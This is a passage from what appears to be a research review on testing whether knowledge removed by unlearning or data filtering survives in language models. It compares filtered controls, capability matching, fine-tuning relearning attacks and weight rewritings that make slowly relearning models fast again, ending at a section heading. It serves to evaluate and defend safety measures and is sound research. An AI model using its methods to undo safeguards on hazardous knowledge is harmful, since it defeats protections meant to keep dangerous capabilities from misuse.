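The filtered model had seen no viral proteins at either stage, so this improvement cannot be recovered knowledge of them. But if an unlearned model had improved this much after fine-tuning on text about other subjects, an experimenter might well have called it recovery. The unfiltered model is a better comparison. The same fine-tuning improved its predictions too, and its lead over the filtered model shrank from about 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's apparent catching up therefore came from practice at the task, which helped both models.

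The remaining explanation is that the models guess answers from clues in the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models had guessed it, so questions that two of the three could guess stayed in. Some interventions also raised multiple-choice scores without supplying correct biology. In one experiment, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the results to filtered models' training data. They expected this to lower the scores, but it often raised them. They suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

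Another attack adjusted the filtered models' activations to improve their answers to 32 practice questions. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test but not when the options were hidden, which also suggests that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options.

Shortcuts and partial inference probably explain most of the 34%, since either could help a model choose among visible options without knowing the answer. The scores at chance don't prove this, because the test without options was harder for the unfiltered model too, and so may miss weak knowledge that helps a model recognise the right answer.

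The filter might also have removed many multiple-choice questions about biology, giving the filtered model less practice with the test format than the unfiltered one. The format check described earlier makes this an unlikely reason for its lower score. After extra practice with the format, the unfiltered model still scored 9.8 points higher than the mildly filtered one (45.6% versus 35.8%). The check does not explain why the filtered model beats guessing, because the model may still use its shortcuts after practicing the format.

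### Mixed documents and classifier errors

Filtering whole documents is difficult because many mix subjects. GPT-2 trained on documents selected for being in English, but some quoted a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French from them. Keeping such documents lets a model learn from the quotations, but dropping them also removes much harmless English.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, aiming to produce models that lacked medical knowledge but kept knowledge of related biology. A small classifier labelled each token in a collection of educational web pages as medical or not. One method, loss masking, left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

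Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate that worked fastest. The model unlearned with RMU needed the fewest tokens. The model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many.

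In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with biology in English Wikipedia, using models with 254 million weights. Their weak filter dropped articles classified as biology. Their strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as the unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, or 85 million tokens, and the strictly filtered model needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

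Treating each filtered model as the never-trained control gives the following savings for the RMU models:

| Control | Relearning time compared with RMU | Savings of the RMU model |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, filtered documents | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Rathi and Radford, loss masking | 3 times | 67% |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | 13 times | 92% |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | 6.5 times | 85% |
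| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 7 times | 86% |

The first three rows describe the same unlearned model, but its savings range from 33% to 92% depending on the control. The document-filtered control had probably learned some medicine from passages in documents the filter kept, which would give it a head start and make the RMU model seem to have kept less.

Token removal may cause the opposite error. A model trained this way has hardly seen medical words, let alone medical facts. When asked about bone cysts, one filtered model called them a type of bacteria. During the attack, such a control has to learn the vocabulary and style of medicine as well as its facts. Success is measured by how well the model predicts medical papers, which depends on all three. The RMU model may have kept the vocabulary even if it lost many of the facts, so savings of 92% do not mean that 92% of its medical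 knowledge survived.

The difference between the two kinds of filtering also varies between studies. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which mainly concerns adding suppression to filtering, found that in models with one billion weights, relearning took only about 2.2 times as long after token removal as after document filtering. In the Wikipedia experiment, it hardly mattered whether the weak or strict filter was used. Encyclopedia articles usually keep to their subject more closely than web pages do, which may have helped both filters catch most of the biology.

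Classifier errors can weaken a control even if every document or token has a clear correct label. Rathi and Radford tested this by randomly reversing some of their classifier's labels before training. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also removes more of the text that the model was supposed to keep.

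O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist is too broad. In the test that included web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target material. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so the strict filter would drop any page that contained both, even a harmless one. A control trained on the remaining text therefore lacks some ordinary biology as well as hazardous biology.

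Even with accurate labels, a model may learn the relevant skills from text about other subjects, because the classifier only flags text about the forbidden one. Rathi and Radford note that some highly influential tokens could pass the classifier for this reason.

### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Knowledge localization is meant to handle imperfect labels better. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of the model for the forbidden subject. In Shilov and colleagues' method, text labelled as being on that subject can change only the reserved weights. Text known to be harmless trains the rest of the model with the reserved part switched off, and unlabelled text can change any weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

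Shilov and colleagues found that much of what the model learns from unlabelled hazardous text also ends up in the reserved weights. They showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were removed, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it.

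In the Wikipedia experiment, the localized model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to models with up to five billion weights and several removable subjects. The paper treats separately trained filtered models as the gold standard for removing an ability, but its method removed the target abilities far better than filtering did when only part of the data had labels. So a filtered model can serve as the standard only if the filter finds nearly all the relevant text.

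A localized model could therefore contain less knowledge of the target than a badly filtered one. But it has trained on the target data, and deleting the reserved weights may leave some of that knowledge in other weights. Shilov and colleagues compared a localized model with a weakly filtered one of similar general ability. The localized model relearned biology faster at first, but the two later progressed at the same rate. The researchers take the faster start as a sign that some of the biology had been removed only superficially. An experimenter also needs a never-trained control to measure how much knowledge a localized model still has.

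### What a filtered model can stand in for

A filtered model can show roughly how much an attack teaches a model that lacks most of the target knowledge. Filtering errors can bias the estimate of recovered knowledge in either direction. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 41% after a short attack and a filtered control reaches 36%, giving an estimate of five points recovered. If two of the control's points came from hazardous documents that the filter missed, this estimate is too low. If the control would have scored three points higher with the harmless biology that the filter removed, the estimate is too high. Correcting both errors gives four points, but an experimenter would not normally know the size of either.

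Experimenters can test this by repeating the comparison with controls made by different filters. If a much stricter filter barely changes the excess, as in the Wikipedia experiment, missed documents probably matter little. If it changes the result as much as token removal did for medicine, the experimenter should report the range of results.

The control also has to come from the same family as the unlearned model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are suitable controls for unlearned versions of their unfiltered model, since the architecture, the amount of training and most of the data are the same, but they are poor controls for an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before unlearning, Llama scores 64.6% on the questions without easy shortcuts, compared with 43.2% for the unfiltered model, and it may also learn from the attack text at a different rate.

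A model whose training data was filtered by topic cannot replace one retrained without a particular set of papers, because the filter also removes textbooks and news stories on the same subject.

Filtering is also less likely to provide a suitable control for a behavioural tendency. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model with 1.7 billion weights that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant than an unfiltered model to fine-tuning on compliance with harmful requests, and examples in the prompt made it comply more easily. They suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and appear in few documents, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge. If a model can still pick up the tendency from ordinary text after harmful text is removed, the experimenter has no control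 that lacks it.

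## Matching the compared models in general capability

A never-trained control can show how much an attack teaches, but only if the control learns from the attack text about as well as the unlearned model does. Two models can differ in this ability for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. A model that handles scientific prose well may pick up a fact from one sentence, while a weaker model needs to see it many times, and a model damaged by unlearning may learn almost nothing. If the control is weaker, the unlearned model's better learning looks like recovery, whereas a weaker unlearned model may learn so poorly that a real recovery is hidden.

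Knowledge of nearby subjects has a similar effect, since a model that knows general virology can infer more from a paper about one virus. The starting score also matters, especially when the result is a relearning time. If two models learn at the same rate, the one that starts further from the threshold takes longer to reach it.

For two models with the same score before the attack,

measured excess = recovered knowledge + (unlearned model's learning − control's learning)

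Matching is meant to bring the difference in brackets to zero. In an invented example, laboratories A and B each unlearn biology from their own model, and both use the same filtered model as a control.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| General test | 65% | 50% |
| Biology before the attack | 27% | 27% |
| Biology after the attack | 56% | 50% |
| Shared control after the attack | 45% | 45% |
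| Excess over the shared control | 11 points | 5 points |
| Control of equal general ability, after the attack | 52% | 40% |
| Excess over that control | 4 points | 10 points |

Measured against the shared control, A's model seems to have recovered more than twice as much knowledge as B's. But seven of its 11 points come from A's model being better at learning than the control. B's model is worse at learning than the control, so the comparison understated its recovery by five points. With matched controls, the ranking reverses, and B's method is found to have left more knowledge behind. The biology scores before the attack were all the same, so this could not have been predicted from them.

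### Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi took some care over matching their models in an experiment on medical knowledge. They tested whether a developer can make a subject harder to relearn by training against it throughout pretraining, in addition to filtering it out. They trained models with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1,030 million weights from scratch on educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per weight. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and the filtered models trained without the highest-ranked pages, which contained 20% of the tokens. In a test, this filter removed 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

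Glarou and Jaggi trained the suppressed models on the same filtered text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages. This increased the computation by about 2%. For comparison, they applied RMU to the finished filtered models, using as much medical text as suppression had used, and trained other models with individual medical tokens removed.

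They chose settings that kept the models close in general ability. At the largest size, the models' loss on general text ranged from 0.02 below the unfiltered model's to 0.06 above it, a spread of about 8% in perplexity. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model of the same size did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

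| Weights | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token removal | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The RMU results show that RMU itself slows relearning a little. Each training step used 40,960 tokens, so the difference between 0.10 and 0.15 million tokens is only about one step. The results do not measure recovery, because the filtered models had little medical knowledge for RMU to hide. To measure it, an experimenter would also have to apply RMU to the unfiltered model. If that model relearned faster than the filtered model with RMU, surviving knowledge would be a good explanation.

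Glarou and Jaggi also measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions, without showing any answer options. At 521 million weights, the RMU model's loss was initially 5.35 above the unfiltered model's, and the filtered model's was 1.37 above it. Once each predicted PubMed papers as well as the unfiltered model did, the gaps were 1.63 for the RMU model and 1.54 for the filtered model. The attack had undone RMU and left a model with about as little medical knowledge as the filtered one, as one would expect if there had been little such knowledge for RMU to suppress.

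The same figures show a weakness in using a PubMed loss as the target. The filtered model reached the target loss after about three steps, but its answers to medical questions had not improved. It had probably learned how medical papers are usually worded, but few of the facts in them.

The suppressed models are harder to explain. They had processed the removed pages, so they don't count as never-trained under the historical definition. If the suppression batches were as large as the ordinary ones, the largest suppressed model had processed about 400 million tokens of medical text, roughly 200 times as much as the attack later used. Yet it relearned the most slowly, needing about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered model. General weakness probably doesn't explain this, because the model predicted general text better than the RMU model did and had a lower loss on biology questions.

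The largest suppressed model may have taken longer to reach the finishing line partly because it started further away. Before the attack, its PubMed loss was 8.04 above the line, compared with 4.05 for the RMU model and 0.21 for the filtered one. But the RMU model closed its gap in fewer than four steps, while the suppressed model needed 51. The suppressed model's weights may also still contain information about medicine, since training a model to make correct statements improbable could in principle leave a record of which statements are correct.

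These results come from one pretraining run per model, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. The difference between filtering and suppression is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between filtering and RMU could be.

### Architecture and training

The architecture, optimizer and number of training tokens are the easiest things to match, because the developer sets them in advance. O'Brien and colleagues kept the token count equal by repeating some of the permitted text, and Glarou and Jaggi trained all models of a given size for the same number of steps.

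This leaves the content of the training text unmatched. When a filter removes a fifth of the tokens, other text replaces them, so the model trains more on other subjects. At every size, Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models predicted general text slightly better than the unfiltered ones but did worse on biology questions. Chance differences between training runs also remain.

### General ability, damage and repair

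To match general ability, an experimenter can adjust the strength of a method, or choose among saved versions of a model, until the compared models have equal loss on general text. Trying several strengths and comparing the whole curves is more informative. Glarou and Jaggi did this for suppression and found that more strength at first made relearning much slower while raising general loss only slightly, but beyond a certain point it mostly damaged the model. A comparison at a single strength could have fallen on either part of the curve.

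Loss on general text is an average, so severe damage to one subject can barely change it. Glarou and Jaggi trained two suppressed models with 224 million weights each. In one, pretraining and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, and in the other, the two stages used separate ones. Both models' general loss was 0.09 above the unfiltered model's, but on biology papers, the loss rose by 54.1 in the model with shared averages and by 2.0 in the other. The model with shared averages was also much worse at predicting medical papers, yet it needed less fine-tuning to recover, because most of that extra loss disappeared within a few steps.

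General scores can show whether an attack has repaired a damaged model. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked their unlearned models with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. The table compares the Zephyr-7B model described earlier, which gradient ascent had broken, with a Llama model unlearned with RMU. Target accuracy is the average of biology and cybersecurity for Zephyr, but biology alone for Llama.

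| Model | Test | Original | After unlearning | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | Target | 69.8% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | General | 65.7% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | Target | 54.6% | 24.5% | 41.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent | General | 60.4% | 26.3% | 54.5% |

The RMU model regained nearly all of its lost biology accuracy while its general accuracy stayed the same, so a recovery in general capability can't explain the gain. The Zephyr model regained 83% of its lost general accuracy but only 55% of its lost target accuracy.

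These figures support Ataee and Triantafillou's conclusion that the attack repaired the Zephyr model, but the repair could also have recovered knowledge. If the biology was still in the weights, a model that regained its command of language could use that knowledge again, and 50 documents could hardly have taught it that much. Alternatively, the model may have regained only the ability to exploit clues in the answer options. To find out, an experimenter could damage a filtered model with gradient ascent, repair it with the same 50 documents, and test it on the same questions. If it also reached 41%, the Zephyr model's rise would not be evidence of surviving knowledge.

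The same attack barely restored Llama-3.1-8B's general accuracy after gradient ascent, raising it from 26.8% to 28.7%, though a stronger attack might have restored more.

TRIAGE, the method that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, offers a way to detect such damage from inside the model. For each weight, it calculates the average squared gradient of the loss on a sample of text, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It then measures how much unlearning changed these values for target text, text on neighbouring subjects and general text:

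ratio = change on general text / larger of the changes on target and neighbouring text

TRIAGE classes a model as globally damaged if the ratio is at least 0.75 and the change on general text exceeds 1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.03 after RMU and 2.2 after gradient ascent. A general-knowledge test would also have detected the damage from gradient ascent. The ratio does not show whether the target knowledge is gone.

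### Knowledge of neighbouring subjects

Models with similar scores on the target subject and on general questions can still differ in what they know about nearby subjects. Ataee and Triantafillou compared RMU with a variant called Adaptive-RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. The two unlearned models scored 33% and 27% on hazardous biology and 65% and 61% on general questions. But the RMU model answered 49% of 166 ordinary virology questions correctly, and the Adaptive-RMU model answered 31%. Using a single control for both models would make it hard to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of surviving hazardous knowledge.

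An experimenter can test the models on questions from the neighbouring field and choose ones that score alike. Accuracy on 166 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small differences will go unnoticed. Two models with similar scores may also know different things, since one may be good at genetics and the other at immunology.

The compared models can be too closely matched. If the neighbouring questions overlap with the target, a control can equal the unlearned model's score on them only by knowing some of the target material. The control will then have knowledge to recover, so the comparison will underestimate what survived in the unlearned model. The neighbouring questions should therefore cover only what the developer meant the model to keep.

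### Accuracy on the target before the attack

Matching the models' target accuracy before the attack makes a later rise in accuracy easier to interpret, but it doesn't ensure that they have the same knowledge. As the invented models showed, models with the same accuracy may have hidden the facts, lost them or never had them.

This is a serious problem if experimenters choose a control by its score. Suppose an unlearned model scores 27%, and they compare it with another released model that has equal general ability and also scores 27%, not knowing that its developer had suppressed its knowledge of biology too. After the attack the two models score 58% and 57%, and the experimenters conclude that both learned the biology from the text. A model that lacked the knowledge would have reached 45%, so they have missed 13 points of recovery. A model qualifies as a control because of its training data,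 and a low score is not a substitute for that.

When comparing two unlearning methods, pairing a model that hides the facts with one that lacks them is no longer a mistake, because the attack is supposed to reveal that difference. Xiao and colleagues made such a comparison in May 2026, after noticing that their main results were hard to interpret. Their models had different accuracies before the attack, and some had lost much more general ability than others. For example, the RMU model scored 45.5% on MMLU after biology unlearning, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

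The comparison uses pairs of the saved versions described earlier, chosen because they had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. In each pair, one version came from MLP Breaking with the filter, and the other came from the same method with MCU added. Both stayed within the same limit on general loss.

| Questions | Method | Unlearning steps | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
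| Cybersecurity | Without MCU | 96 | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU | 208 | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Without MCU | 154 | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU | 231 | 22.8% | 25.4% |

MCU kept its advantage after matching, but the advantage looked smaller when measured by the rise in accuracy. In the main cybersecurity results, accuracy rose by 17.0 points without MCU and 5.7 with it, a difference of 11.3 points. In the matched pair, the rises were 15.3 and 8.7 points, a difference of 6.6. The difference in accuracy after the attack hardly changed, at 5.6 points in the main results and 6.3 in the matched pair.

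The pairs also had almost the same loss on general text, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. But the MCU versions had been through 50% more unlearning steps for biology and more than twice as many for cybersecurity, which may explain some of their resistance. The test also used only one fifth of the questions, about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so the 4.2-point difference for biology could easily be chance.

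### The attacker's effort

The same attack settings may suit one model and not another. Ataee and Triantafillou used one learning rate throughout, and argue that a fixed budget makes the results comparable across methods. Their comparison shows which models recover most readily under that attack, but not which would do so under an attack adapted to each model. The difference can be large, as Chen and colleagues found when they halved the learning rate.

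Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate at which each model learned fastest. At the largest size, the best rate for the RMU model was twice that for the filtered one, so a single rate would have put one of them at a disadvantage. They also fine-tuned each model with the optimizer that had pretrained it. They pretrained their main models with the Muon optimizer, and attacks on these models were slower with the more common AdamW. A control pretrained with a different optimizer from the unlearned model's could therefore seem to learn slowly only because the attack's optimizer didn't match the one used to pretrain it.

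Equal effort means giving the control as thorough a search as the unlearned model. Otherwise the unlearned model's result is the best of many attempts and the control's is the best of a few, which makes recovery look larger than it is.

Because even a careful search covers only one kind of attack, Xiao and colleagues also tried training the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the revealed facts. This raised accuracy on held-out biology facts to 64.7% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 31.8% for MLP Breaking with the filter, and 28.0% when MCU was added. An attacker who had the original model would not need this attack, but an experimenter can still use it to test a defence.

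### A protocol for a matched comparison

1. Train an original model and a never-trained control with the same architecture, optimizer and number of tokens. Choose the control by its training data, whatever its score on the target, and train more than one of each if possible.
2. Apply the unlearning method to both models. The treated control then shows how much the method itself damages a model or slows its learning. Keep an untreated control as well, since the method may affect a model without the target knowledge differently.
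3. Before the attack, measure loss on general text and accuracy on general, neighbouring and target questions. Decide in advance how large a difference in general and neighbouring scores is acceptable. If the models differ by more, adjust the strength of unlearning or choose other saved versions.
4. Tune the attack separately for each model, with the same number of trials and a set of target questions that plays no part in the final test.
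5. Attack all the models with the same text and test them on facts that the text does not contain. Record general and neighbouring scores along with target accuracy at several points, so that repair is visible when it happens.
6. Calculate the excess from the final scores:

   excess = Acc(treated original after attack) − Acc(treated control after attack)

7. Repeat the comparison at another strength of unlearning and with another kind of attack. Report the differences that remain between the models, and treat an excess as recovery only if those differences are too small to account for it.

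## When relearning speed reflects the form of the weights and not their knowledge

Two models can match in training, general ability and starting score and still learn at different speeds, because two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function and respond very differently to fine-tuning. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues used this fact to make the strongest recent objection to inferring what a model knows from relearning curves. A model that relearns slowly may hold as much information as one that relearns quickly and differ only in how its weights express the function.

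### One function in two forms

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a × b × input. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) give the same output for every input, since both products equal 1. If we fine-tune both versions to double their input, using gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and an input of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 2)². Its gradient is (ab − 2)b with respect to a and (ab − 2)a with respect to b.

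| | First form | Second form |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 4 and 0.25 |
| Gradients | −1 and −1 | −0.25 and −4 |
| Weights after one step | 1.01 and 1.01 | 4.0025 and 0.29 |
| Output after one step | 1.020 | 1.161 |

The second form has moved eight times as far towards the target. In general, under plain gradient descent, multiplying a weight by 4 and compensating elsewhere has the same effect as leaving it alone and dividing its learning rate by 16. Rewriting a model in this way therefore gives different weights different effective learning rates, which tuning one overall learning rate can't fully cancel.

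The rewriting doesn't change what information the weights hold. Anyone can convert either form into the other, so both have the same mutual information with any fact.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) showed that two such equivalent networks can compute very different functions after a single update. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) found the same in small transformers trained on clock arithmetic. In 45 pairs of models whose output probabilities differed by less than a ten-billionth, applying the same training step to both models made their outputs diverge.

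### Hitting time and the fastest form

Rosati and colleagues measure relearning by its hitting time, the number of updates an attack needs before the loss on the attack data falls to a chosen threshold ε:

hitting time = smallest t for which the expected loss after t updates ≤ ε

If the loss never gets that low, the hitting time is infinite. The hitting time depends on the attack as much as on the model, so an experimenter has to specify which weights the attack trains, the optimizer, the step sizes and how the attack samples its data.

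Suppose a developer wants to promise that an attack on a model with no information about some subject will need at least B updates. If the promise rests only on the amount of information, it must be the same for every equivalent form of the model, because they all hold the same amount. So

B ≤ hitting time of the fastest equivalent form

If three forms need 1,000, 300 and 40 updates, B can't exceed 40, even if the developer releases the form that needs 1,000. Such a promise could still be useful if even the fastest form needs many updates.

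An attacker can also change the form of the weights before fine-tuning. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to increase the resources needed to fine-tune released models. They rejected simple equivalent rewritings of the weights as a defence because an informed attacker can detect and reverse them with negligible effort. They measure the difficulty of an attack by the resources that the least demanding successful strategy needs, including any search for good settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker can also undo a broad class of more elaborate methods for slowing fine-tuning, although this makes the model proportionally larger.

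### Instant relearning with nothing to recover

How low can the limit on B go? Rosati and colleagues give an example in which it is a single update. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label Y that the model should predict is simply X. The model has one weight, a, and its output is Z = aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and says nothing about the label. In the notation used earlier, I(Y; Z) = 0. The attack then goes as follows:

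1. The loss on any example is ½(aX − X)². Since X² = 1, this equals ½(a − 1)², which is 0.5 at the start.
2. The gradient is a − 1, or −1 at the start.
3. With a step size of 1, the new weight is 0 − (−1) = 1.
4. The output is now X, which is always the right label, and the loss is zero.

Under the counterfactual definition, there was nothing to recover, even though a relearning curve this steep looks like recovery. The developer would have released the same weight of zero if the labels had been reversed, with Y = −X. The model learned the rule from the attack data, and it learned so fast because the input already contained everything else it needed.

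With a second weight, so that Z = abX, the hitting time depends on which weights the developer picks to make the output zero. Both (0, 1) and (0, 0) do this. From (0, 1), one step leads to (1, 1) and a perfect score. At (0, 0), both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves and the hitting time is infinite, although a small random change to the weights would let it start moving.

Rosati and colleagues also built a larger version using Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights. They kept the language model fixed and attached a small classifier for sorting news articles into four topics. They set one part of the classifier to zero, so its output was the same for every article. They then multiplied another part by a scale factor, which did not change the output, and trained the zeroed part at a fixed learning rate until the classifier sorted 70% of a set of test articles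 correctly.

| Scale factor | Median number of updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 306 |
| 0.015 | More than 500 |

A scale factor of 0.02 lowers the effective learning rate by a factor of 2,500. Raising the actual learning rate by the same factor restores the original curve exactly, so the slow versions offer no real resistance to relearning. Searching over learning rates for each model, as Lee and colleagues did with their distilled students, protects against this simplest version of the problem, but less so against rewritings that speed up learning in some weights and slow it in others.

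### Slow relearning with the information intact

The opposite error is also possible. The one-weight model described earlier keeps the label of one example in the sign of its weight, however small later training makes that weight. Rosati and colleagues use this model to show that the order of training affects the hitting time but not the information.

Suppose training has 11 steps, each of which moves the weight halfway towards the current label. One label is +1 and the rest are zero. The attack then trains on the example labelled +1, and each update moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to that label. The attack succeeds when the weight is within 0.1 of the label.

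| When the model saw the example | Weight at release | Information about the label | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the 11 steps | 0.5 | 1 bit | 16 updates |
| First of the 11 steps | 0.0005 | 1 bit | 22 updates |
| Never | 0 | None | 22 updates |

The model that was trained on the example first still stores the whole label, but it relearns no faster than the never-trained control. Its savings score is zero, so an experimenter relying on that score would conclude that the information was gone.

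Order also affects relearning in real language models. Rosati and colleagues inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a longer run of Pythia-160M. The later the block came, the faster the model tended to relearn the task, with a sharp drop near the end for news classification and a smaller one for a writing task. They didn't measure how much information survived. Glarou and Jaggi varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps fixed and general loss roughly equal, and found that a later start made medicine harder to relearn.

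### The Deep Ignorance models in other forms

The most important test uses the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues rewrote some of each model's weights without changing its outputs, speeding up learning in the filtered model and slowing it in the unfiltered one. They then fine-tuned the models for 293 updates on WMDP-Bio questions with their answers, using plain gradient descent, and tested them on 100 held-out questions. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs, which differed only in the order of the questions. The last column gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

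| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Updates to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

On the training questions, the sped-up filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model took longer than the filtered model in all three runs, although it had trained on the hazardous biology and nobody had removed anything from it. Slow learning therefore does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

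The held-out scores are less clear. As released, the filtered model finished 14.7 points behind the unfiltered one. Speeding it up narrowed the gap by 8.7 points, to 6.0. With only three runs, the standard error of the remaining gap is about four points, and the 100-question test adds further uncertainty. The true remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly as large as the original.

The comparison is also lopsided because Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model. If an attacker can choose the form, the comparison should use each model's fastest one. Comparing 69.3% with 68.9% instead compares a filtered model in a favourable form with an unfiltered model in whatever form its training produced. If rewriting the unfiltered model also sped it up, some of the gap would reopen.

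It is also uncertain whether the sped-up model learned much biology. The attack text consisted of questions from the test itself, so the model could have picked up the question writers' habits. Such shortcuts alone could explain its score of 54.0%, since large models have scored about as much without seeing the questions. The slowed unfiltered model, meanwhile, may have become worse at the test instead of learning slowly. O'Brien and colleagues measured 52.8% for the unfiltered model on the full test before any attack, and rewriting the weights leaves that score unchanged. The slowed model scored lower after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made it worse at the test unless the 100 held-out questions were unusually hard for it.

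Rosati and colleagues call the tamper resistance that O'Brien and colleagues reported "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the finding to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering and unlearning may still be useful. The evidence supports the narrower claim, because the original attacks were far longer and used scientific papers instead of test questions, and the reanalysis leaves out the models with safeguards added after training.

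The choice of optimizer also matters. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying a weight by 4 divides its effective learning rate by exactly 16. AdamW, a common choice for fine-tuning, adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so the same rewriting would divide the effective rate by roughly 4. The effect would probably be weaker, but it wouldn't disappear.

Ordinary training settings can change relearning speed a lot, even without any rewriting. In AdamW experiments from February, Rosati and colleagues found that the same filtered model reached only 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 updates at one learning rate, and passed 60% after about 126 updates at three times that rate. It was still slower at the higher rate than most of the unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the same test, which needed between 20 and 66 updates. But Llama knew more biology before unlearning,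 and the comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of filtering.

### A scrubbed model and a control that never learned the task

In a smaller experiment, Rosati and colleagues included a control that had never learned the task. They trained BERT-Tiny, a language model with two main layers, to sort news articles into four topics. They then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news by pushing its activations for those articles towards its activations for sport and technology articles. Accuracy on world and business news fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other two topics was 96.3%.

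They fine-tuned the scrubbed model until it could again tell world news from business news with at least 75% accuracy and a low enough loss. They fine-tuned two other models the same way, one with random weights and one with BERT-Tiny's ordinary pretraining but no training on the news topics.

| Model | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| Random weights | More than 1,000 |
| Scrubbed, average of three runs | 252 ± 67 |
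| Pretrained, never adapted to the topics | 75 ± 5 |
| Scrubbed, one run | 280 |
| The same scrubbed model, rewritten | 25 |

The scrubbed model's savings are about 75% or more relative to the model with random weights, but negative relative to the pretrained control, because the scrubbed model took more than three times as long as that control to learn the task. General pretraining was evidently enough to make the task easy to learn, so the savings relative to random weights are not strong evidence of surviving knowledge.

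However, this control is poorly matched. It had no training on sport and technology articles either, and classified only 34.1% of them correctly. A better control would learn those two topics first and then undergo the same attack. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the scrubbed model's slowness came from scrubbing and how much from having already adapted to a different task.

The rewriting changed neither the scrubbed model's outputs nor its activations, but it cut the relearning time from 280 updates to 25. The scrubbed model therefore relearned much more slowly than the pretrained control before the rewriting and three times as fast as the control after it. This is a single run, and both forms did best at the highest of the three learning rates that Rosati and colleagues tried, so a higher rate might have narrowed the difference.

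### Which experiments the objection affects

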